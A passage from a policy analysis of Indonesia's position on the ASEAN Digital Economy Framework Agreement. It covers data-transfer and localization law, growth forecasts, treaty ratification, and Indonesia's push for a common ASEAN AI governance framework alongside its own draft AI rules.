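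Under the rule Gan described, Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand could, for example, agree to let insurers move customer records freely among the three countries even if Indonesia stayed out. If consensus were required, one reluctant government could hold up the plan. Indonesia could join once its own regulators were satisfied, and meanwhile take part fully in linking payment systems.

This makes the treaty easier for Indonesia to accept but also weakens Indonesia's influence. Countries that start early will probably write the technical standards, and latecomers may have to accept them as they are. Singapore is well placed to start early, particularly because it chairs ASEAN in 2027, when the agreement is due to take effect.

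### Indonesia's own rules on transferring data

The Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 (Law No. 27) is one of the two Indonesian instruments that matter most for the agreement's data provisions. It permits transfers abroad on three grounds, which Article 56 requires an organization to consider in order. For example, a private clinic in Surabaya that wants to store patient records with a cloud provider in Malaysia must first establish whether Malaysia protects personal data at least as well as Indonesia does. If not, the clinic must ensure adequate and binding safeguards, for instance in its contract with the provider. If it cannot do that, it needs the patients' consent.

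DEFA could simplify the first of these checks. techUK expected the agreement to create a system for countries to recognize each other's data protection regimes, loosely modelled on the European Union's practice of declaring another country's protection adequate. If Indonesia and Malaysia recognized each other's laws, the clinic would not need to compare them itself. Recognition would make the two laws interoperable without harmonizing them. Without it, the clinic could still rely on safeguards or consent.

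Government Regulation 71 of 2019 governs where organizations may keep electronic systems and data. Public operators, meaning state bodies and those they appoint, must keep theirs in Indonesia unless the necessary storage technology is unavailable there. Private operators may use facilities abroad if Indonesian authorities can still supervise them effectively and obtain access. Financial regulators set further rules for their sector.

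The strictest localization rule therefore applies to the state's data, and most private companies already have the freedom that a digital trade agreement would probably promise. RCEP's chapter on electronic commerce excludes information held by governments. If DEFA has a similar exclusion, Indonesia could comply with an article against unnecessary localization without changing the basic structure of Regulation 71. The requirement to give authorities access could cause more difficulty, because a Malaysian cloud provider might face conflicting duties if Malaysian law restricted disclosure. Financial data could also be contentious, which is one reason to proceed sector by sector.

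### What Airlangga's ministry wants from the agreement

The Coordinating Ministry for Economic Affairs has promoted DEFA mainly as a way to reach customers. In a statement after the signing, Airlangga called it a "new engine of economic growth" and emphasized micro, small and medium-sized enterprises, according to Antara News' *Indonesia targets ASEAN digital market to boost MSME opportunities* (2026). The ministry expects recognition of electronic documents and signatures to reduce the cost of exporting, which burdens small firms most.

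Payments are Indonesia's most concrete interest in the agreement. Antara News' *Airlangga says ASEAN DEFA could lift Indonesia's digital economy* (2026) reports that Airlangga told retailers in August 2026 that integrating payment systems was "low-hanging fruit". Indonesia has a national standard for QR-code payments, QRIS, which was by then available in five ASEAN countries. A Thai tourist who can pay a Balinese stallholder by scanning a QRIS code does not need rupiah, and the stallholder does not need a card terminal. Indonesia therefore has a working payment system that it would like its neighbours to connect to, but it has no equivalent in AI regulation.

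In these statements, Airlangga treated AI as an industry for Indonesia to build. He grouped it with cybersecurity, data centres and cloud computing as a field in which greater capacity could make Indonesian companies more competitive. In August he also said a larger digital economy would need data centres and green energy. He did not ask for common AI rules in either statement. He expected DEFA to strengthen data protection standards and cooperation against online fraud.

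Antara's reports of his remarks also don't mention data sovereignty, the idea that a country should control data about its own people and institutions, though a Komdigi official raised "digital sovereignty" with ASEAN's digital officials in mid-2026. The economic ministry has expressed the same concern less directly, by keeping customs declarations. A government that wants investors to build data centres in Indonesia may benefit both when foreign companies can send data there freely and when some Indonesian data stays in the country.

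Indonesia also has a motive outside the region. According to Antara News' *Indonesia to sign ASEAN digital economy pact on Nov. 14 in Manila* (2026), it regards DEFA as consistent with its application to join the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries with its own standards on data and digital policy. Commitments in DEFA may help show that Indonesia is willing to accept such standards.

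### The US$2 trillion forecast

Officials say in almost every speech about DEFA that it could double ASEAN's digital economy to US$2 trillion by 2030. President Prabowo repeated the claim at the Manila summit. The figure comes from a Boston Consulting Group study, which assumed that members would carry out the agreement comprehensively. The doubling is relative to a baseline of about US$1 trillion by 2030 without DEFA.

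That baseline now looks much too high. According to Cepeda, a 2026 report by Google, Temasek and Bain & Company puts the region's digital economy at US$368 billion in 2026 and projects that it will pass US$1 trillion only by 2035.

| Projection | Growth needed each year from 2026 |
|---|---|
| US$1 trillion by 2035 (industry report) | About 12% |
| US$1 trillion by 2030 (official baseline without DEFA) | About 28% |
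| US$2 trillion by 2030 (official forecast with DEFA) | About 53% |

Growing at 12% a year, the digital economy would be worth roughly US$575 billion in 2030. To reach US$2 trillion, DEFA would have to more than triple that figure within about three and a half years of taking effect.

Part of the difference between the two studies may come from what they measure. The industry report counts gross merchandise value, the total value of sales through digital services, and the consultants may have included activities that it leaves out. Officials use the US$2 trillion figure without defining it, and they have not lowered it as newer estimates have appeared. In September 2026 the economic ministers predicted US$3 trillion by 2030, according to the Daily Tribune.

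Airlangga's forecast for Indonesia has the same weakness. In August he assumed Indonesia would account for 30 to 40% of the US$2 trillion and concluded that its digital economy could reach US$600 billion, the bottom of that range. In the industry series, Indonesia's digital economy was worth nearly US$100 billion in 2025 and is projected to reach US$446 billion by 2035. Airlangga's figure is about a third higher than that projection and, if he meant 2030 as the regional forecast implies, five years earlier. DEFA may well lower costs for Indonesian exporters, but the headline forecasts are not good evidence of how much.

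### Entry into force and ratification in Indonesia

DEFA takes effect 180 days after all eleven members have signed it. They all signed on 14 November 2026, so it takes effect on 13 May 2027. JETRO had assumed that governments would ratify the agreement first and that it would start in late 2027 or 2028.

At least some countries still have to ratify the agreement. Aquia said in March that the Philippines would have to ratify, and Airlangga has named faster ratification as a priority for Indonesia. Treaties often take effect on a fixed date for members that have completed their domestic procedures and on a later date for each of the others. Press accounts of the 180-day rule do not cover what happens to a member that is late. DEFA is due to start on 13 May, but it may not bind Indonesia until later.

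Indonesia had not decided how to ratify DEFA when it signed. It planned to form a committee of several ministers to decide, according to Antara News. The options are a statute, which requires a vote in parliament, and a presidential regulation, which does not. The committee will consider that DEFA replaces the 2019 e-commerce agreement, which Indonesia ratified by statute, as Law No. 4 of 2021. Using a presidential regulation for a broader agreement would be hard to justify. A 2018 Constitutional Court ruling also supports using a statute, because it extended the requirement of parliamentary approval to treaties that have broad consequences for the public or require changes to statutes.

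In either case, the 2014 Trade Law requires the government to submit DEFA to parliament within 90 days of signing, by 12 February 2027. Parliament then considers whether its approval is needed. If it decides that a statute is necessary, it will have about three months to pass one before the agreement takes effect. Indonesia took more than two and a half years to ratify the 2019 agreement. Four days after the signing, Liputan6's *Sekjen ASEAN Tekankan Pentingnya Pemberlakuan DEFA* (2026) reported that ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, had stressed in Manila the importance of bringing DEFA into force.

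## Indonesia's call for a common ASEAN AI framework and its own unfinished rules

On 17 June 2026 Meutya Hafid, the minister in charge of Komdigi, told the Asia Economic Summit in Jakarta that ASEAN countries should develop a common framework for governing AI. Indonesia had endorsed texts agreed by all members at the ministers' meetings, but this proposal was Indonesia's own. Indonesia had no finished AI regulation at the time, and Komdigi was still drafting its main rules in October.

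### What Meutya asked for

Much of the speech was about inequality. According to Antara, Meutya warned that if only some people and countries can use AI, the gap between them and everyone else will grow. She also spoke about crime, since fraud now costs almost nothing to commit and a deepfake made in one country can deceive people in another. Both problems are reasons for governments to work together, but they need different responses. Unequal access is mostly a matter of money, computing power and training, which a governance framework does not supply. Cross-border fraud requires police cooperation and perhaps common rules on deepfakes.

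Meutya was also concerned about regions whose digital economies grow "while the real value flows out to platforms headquartered far away" (Baharudin, 2026, *Digital boom must translate into real economic gains, says Indonesia minister*). She wanted Indonesia to keep more of that value and to use technology to make its farms, fisheries, factories and small businesses more productive. She also argued that others will shape a region's future if they control its data, and that the region could lose its identity if global AI models never learn its languages and values.

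Indonesia proposes that AI in ASEAN should be sovereign, interoperable and trusted. According to Antara, the approach combines national control over data, computing capacity and AI models with open standards, cross-border recognition and shared safeguards that follow ASEAN's AI governance principles.

Suppose a company in Bandung builds a system that helps banks assess loan applicants, and Indonesian regulators require it to test the system for bias. If Malaysia recognized the Indonesian test, a Malaysian bank could rely on it, and the company would not have to pay for a second one. Malaysia would still keep its own law. But this would only work once Indonesia has a testing requirement, which it does not yet have.

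Neither Antara nor Baharudin reports that Meutya asked for binding rules, a new institution or a deadline. ASEAN already had a voluntary guide, a working group and a ministerial commitment to harmonize policy, and in her reported remarks she does not explain what a common framework would add. The term could mean anything from another list of principles to a treaty, but the stated principles suggest something modest. National control and cross-border recognition both let countries keep different laws. Only the shared safeguards would require governments to adopt similar rules, and Indonesia tied those to principles ASEAN had already endorsed.

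### Josephine Teo's case for principles

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, spoke after Meutya at the summit and agreed with her on several points, but was more cautious about regulation. Teo (2026) argued in *Keynote Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Economic Summit* that existing laws can deal with some of the risks. Employment law, for example, may already cover an AI tool that discriminates against workers. Other laws, such as those on AI-generated material during elections, may need updating. Because the science is still changing, Teo said, "it is sometimes more useful to set out the principles" than to prescribe regulation. She said that Singapore had taken this approach and that ASEAN had broadly followed it in its Guide.

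ASEAN's experience supports Teo's argument. Officials could extend the Guide to generative AI within a year because it was voluntary. Amending a treaty would have taken much longer, and companies would meanwhile have had to follow rules written for older technology.

The approach is weakest against the harms Meutya described, because people who use deepfakes to steal money will not follow voluntary principles. Teo would presumably answer that fraud is already a crime and that governments can update particular laws where they fall short. That is reasonable within one country, but it does not help much when the fraudster and the victim are in different countries.

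The best argument for a common framework is probably bargaining power. A foreign AI company can ignore a request from one government more easily than the same request from eleven. Governments with few AI specialists could also adopt common safeguards instead of writing their own. But Meutya's emphasis on sovereignty weakens this argument. If every member insists on its own computing capacity and models, they will each pay for many of the same things and lose some of the advantage of ASEAN's size.

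The two ministers differ most on sovereignty. Teo called it a legitimate concern but warned against treating it as a race to own every layer of the technology, from chips to applications, which she considered "neither realistic nor helpful for most countries". She proposed that governments instead aim to be able to use and govern AI for the public good, choose their suppliers and partners freely, and build local research institutions and companies. She did not name Indonesia as an example of a country treating sovereignty as a race for ownership.

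The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because control does not always require ownership. Under Indonesia's data rules, for example, the state keeps some control over data that private companies store abroad, on servers the state does not own. Computing capacity and AI models that a foreign company owns and runs overseas seem harder to control, so Meutya's principle would probably require Indonesia to build or host more of that technology itself.

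The ministers also differed on data. Teo accepted restrictions that protect personal data or national security but said onerous ones particularly hurt small companies, which cannot afford to comply. Meutya was more worried about who ends up controlling the data. Their countries' interests help explain the difference. Singapore is a regional base for foreign technology companies and gains when data moves freely, while Indonesia has about 280 million people, whose spending and data are valuable to companies based elsewhere.

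Meutya and Teo did not disagree about binding AI rules that day, since neither is on record as asking for any. Teo said that Singapore, as ASEAN's chair in 2027, would "align AI governance approaches across our region" and invest in shared language models and governance toolkits. This is fairly close to what Meutya requested, although Teo did not explicitly take up the idea of a common AI framework. If Singapore does what Teo promised, Indonesia's proposal could become part of a Singapore-led programme, much as Singapore led the drafting of the Guide.

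### The rules Komdigi is drafting

Six days before the appeal to ASEAN, Meutya told another audience in Jakarta that Indonesia "must have its own regulations regarding AI", according to Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026). At the time, the country had only guidance and draft rules on AI.

| Instrument | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kominfo's ethics circular | Guidance without penalties | Issued in December 2023 |
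| Presidential regulation on a national AI roadmap | Binding, but below a statute | In preparation in October 2026 |
| Presidential regulation on AI ethics | Binding, but below a statute | In preparation in October 2026 |
| AI bill | A statute, if parliament passes it | On the legislative programme since December 2026 |

In the circular, Kominfo asked companies and the operators of electronic systems to follow ethical values such as inclusiveness, transparency, accountability and the protection of personal data. Because a circular is not legislation, a ministry can issue one quickly, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it. Laws such as the one on personal data still apply.

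Komdigi wants the new rules to be an umbrella. "We are not in a position to regulate the entire sector," Meutya said, inviting other parts of the government to write detailed rules for their own fields. The framework gives priority to ten areas:

- food security
- health
- education
- economics and finance
- bureaucratic reform
- politics, law and security
- energy and the environment
- housing
- transport and infrastructure
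- the arts and creative economy

Under this design, the health ministry might decide when a doctor must confirm an AI diagnosis, while financial regulators decide what banks must tell applicants rejected by an algorithm. Specialist regulators know their industries better than Komdigi does. But companies may face up to ten sets of rules, which will probably be issued at different times.

It would also limit what a common ASEAN framework could achieve. Komdigi could align the umbrella regulation with a regional text, but other ministries and regulators would write the sectoral rules, which would contain the obligations that matter most to companies. Komdigi's minister does not represent those bodies at the digital ministers' meetings.

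To show why Indonesia needed specific rules, Meutya pointed to a 2025 case in which the government blocked World App, a service that paid people to have their eyes scanned. The number of people who volunteered surprised officials. The case only partly supports her argument, because the government blocked the service without an AI regulation, and the main problem was the collection of biometric data, which the Personal Data Protection Law covers. But many people had already given up their data before the block, and a rule requiring an assessment before launch might have prevented that.

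Komdigi made little visible progress over the following months. On 17 July, CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026) reported that the government was still preparing rules on the roadmap and on ethics. On 20 October, Liputan6's *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (2026) reported that the same two drafts were in preparation and that Meutya insisted AI development must stay under Indonesia's control. In November the ministry was also working on rules against attacks by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026) reported that Komdigi was cooperating with the national cybersecurity agency on the threat.

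### Whether a presidential regulation is enough

The Jakarta Post's September editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) called it "fundamentally insufficient" to rely only on executive orders and administrative decrees for such a consequential technology. Indonesian law gives that objection some force. Under the 2011 law on legislation, only statutes and regional regulations may contain criminal penalties. A presidential regulation cannot create a new crime, such as making sexual deepfakes, or override an existing statute. A later president could also repeal it without asking parliament.

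The closest the government has come to an answer is Meutya's explanation in June, three months before the editorial, that Komdigi would provide a broad umbrella and leave the details to each sector. A practical argument for this is that the president can issue and revise a regulation much faster than parliament can pass a law, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. But that argument has weakened as the drafts have dragged on. It also doesn't address penalties, because sectoral regulators can only use the powers that existing statutes give them.

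Some members of parliament also want a statute. In November, Commission I, which Meutya used to chair, proposed adding an AI bill to the 2027 legislative programme. *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (Putra, 2026) reports that the commission's deputy chair, Dave Laksono, said Indonesia was falling behind countries with detailed AI rules, including Malaysia and Singapore. Singapore does not fit that description well, since Teo had said in June that it preferred to set out principles.

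Viet Nam adopted binding AI rules without waiting for ASEAN to agree on a framework. Its National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, a month before Viet Nam hosted ASEAN's digital ministers in Hanoi, and the law took effect in March 2026. It divides AI systems into high, medium and low risk and places the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. The law also makes harmonization harder for Indonesia, because a single statute with risk levels is difficult to match with Indonesia's approach of an umbrella regulation and up to ten sets of sectoral rules.

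Commission I did not push hard for its proposed AI bill. It was still working on cybersecurity and broadcasting bills, and it left parliament's legislation body to judge how urgent the AI bill was. Bob Hasan, who chairs that body, said the bill could go on the short-term list if it had an academic draft, a study explaining why a law is needed and what it would regulate. Otherwise, he said, it belonged on the medium-term list.

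Parliament adopted its medium-term list of bills for 2025 to 2029 and its priority list for 2027 on 8 December. Metro TV's *DPR Setujui 64 RUU Masuk Prolegnas Prioritas 2027, Termasuk Pemberantasan TPPO* (2026) reports that the AI bill is one of six new parliamentary proposals on the medium-term list. The headline of Liputan6's *64 RUU Masuk Prolegnas Prioritas 2027, dari AI sampai Pemilu* (2026) also places AI among the 64 priority bills for 2027, but Metro TV's account does not confirm this. Listing a bill only allows work on it to begin, and parliament often carries priority bills over from one year to the next. Parliament proposed the AI bill while the government was still committed to presidential regulations.

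### Shanghai and Manila

Indonesia also pursues AI cooperation outside ASEAN. In July 2026 it became a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, a body that China had proposed a year earlier. Membership gives Indonesia another route to training, technology and a voice in AI governance, without waiting for the ten other ASEAN members to agree. It also fits well with Meutya's principle of sovereignty, because China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls on countries that supply AI to respect the sovereignty and laws of those that receive it.

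Joining an organization for cooperation may be a sign that Indonesia wants to avoid depending on a single group of suppliers. A government worried about foreign control of its data has good reason to work with several partners, although relying more on Chinese technology would create a new dependence. Joining is not evidence that Indonesia would accept AI rules written abroad.

President Prabowo Subianto raised AI with ASEAN's leaders and Japan in Manila on 17 November, three days after the signing of DEFA. Putra (2026) reports in *Di KTT ASEAN-Jepang, Prabowo Tekankan AI Harus dalam Kendali Manusia* that he said it was important to ensure that people use AI safely, with "real and effective" human control. Read literally, this is stricter than the ASEAN Guide, which allows low-risk systems to run with the human out of the loop. But it was one remark in a speech that also covered trade and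 small businesses, and Prabowo did not propose a rule to put it into effect. He asked the other leaders for stronger digital links between their economies and better use of existing economic partnerships.

Prabowo and Meutya both spoke of control, but Prabowo wanted people to control machines, while Meutya, in October, wanted Indonesia to control how AI develops. An American company that closely supervises its own system would satisfy Prabowo's condition but not necessarily Meutya's. Common ASEAN rules could serve human control quite well, for instance by requiring a person to approve certain medical or financial decisions. National control is harder to share because it means each government decides for itself.

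### Why Indonesia wants a regional framework

Indonesia may have called for regional rules in June because its own are late. The timing is consistent with this, since Meutya argued for national regulation on 11 June and for a regional framework on 17 June, while the main drafts at home were unfinished. A government short of specialists could save effort by copying a regional text, and a regional commitment might help Komdigi persuade reluctant ministries.

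A voluntary ASEAN framework of the kind Meutya described would not fill the gap in Indonesia's own rules, because it would give Indonesian regulators no new power to inspect, fine or ban anything. A government that needed rules quickly would probably also have asked for a deadline, but neither report of the speech mentions one. In June, Meutya wanted Indonesia to have its own regulations, and Komdigi was already drafting them without waiting for ASEAN.

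The other explanation, which fits the evidence better, is that Indonesia wants regional cooperation that leaves national control intact. Sovereignty is one of the proposal's principles. Open standards and recognition, the parts that would connect countries, do not require them to have the same law. Meutya raised Indonesian control again in October. In the DEFA negotiations, Indonesia also kept its right to require customs declarations for digital imports.

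The delay at home may still matter, because a government that has not settled its own rules has good reason to avoid detailed regional commitments that it might later have to break or renegotiate. This would make Indonesia more likely to ask for a flexible framework than a strict one.

It is easy to accept this second explanation too quickly, because nearly any voluntary proposal is compatible with national control, and ministers everywhere speak of sovereignty. The best test of it is DEFA, a treaty in which Indonesia accepted a binding ban on import duties for digital transmissions. Teo named Indonesia among the countries that were "key in shaping DEFA outcomes". So Indonesia does not object to binding regional rules in general. It accepted them in digital trade, where it expects to gain customers. In AI, it has asked for common principles and recognition of national rules, but it has not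 yet written its own.
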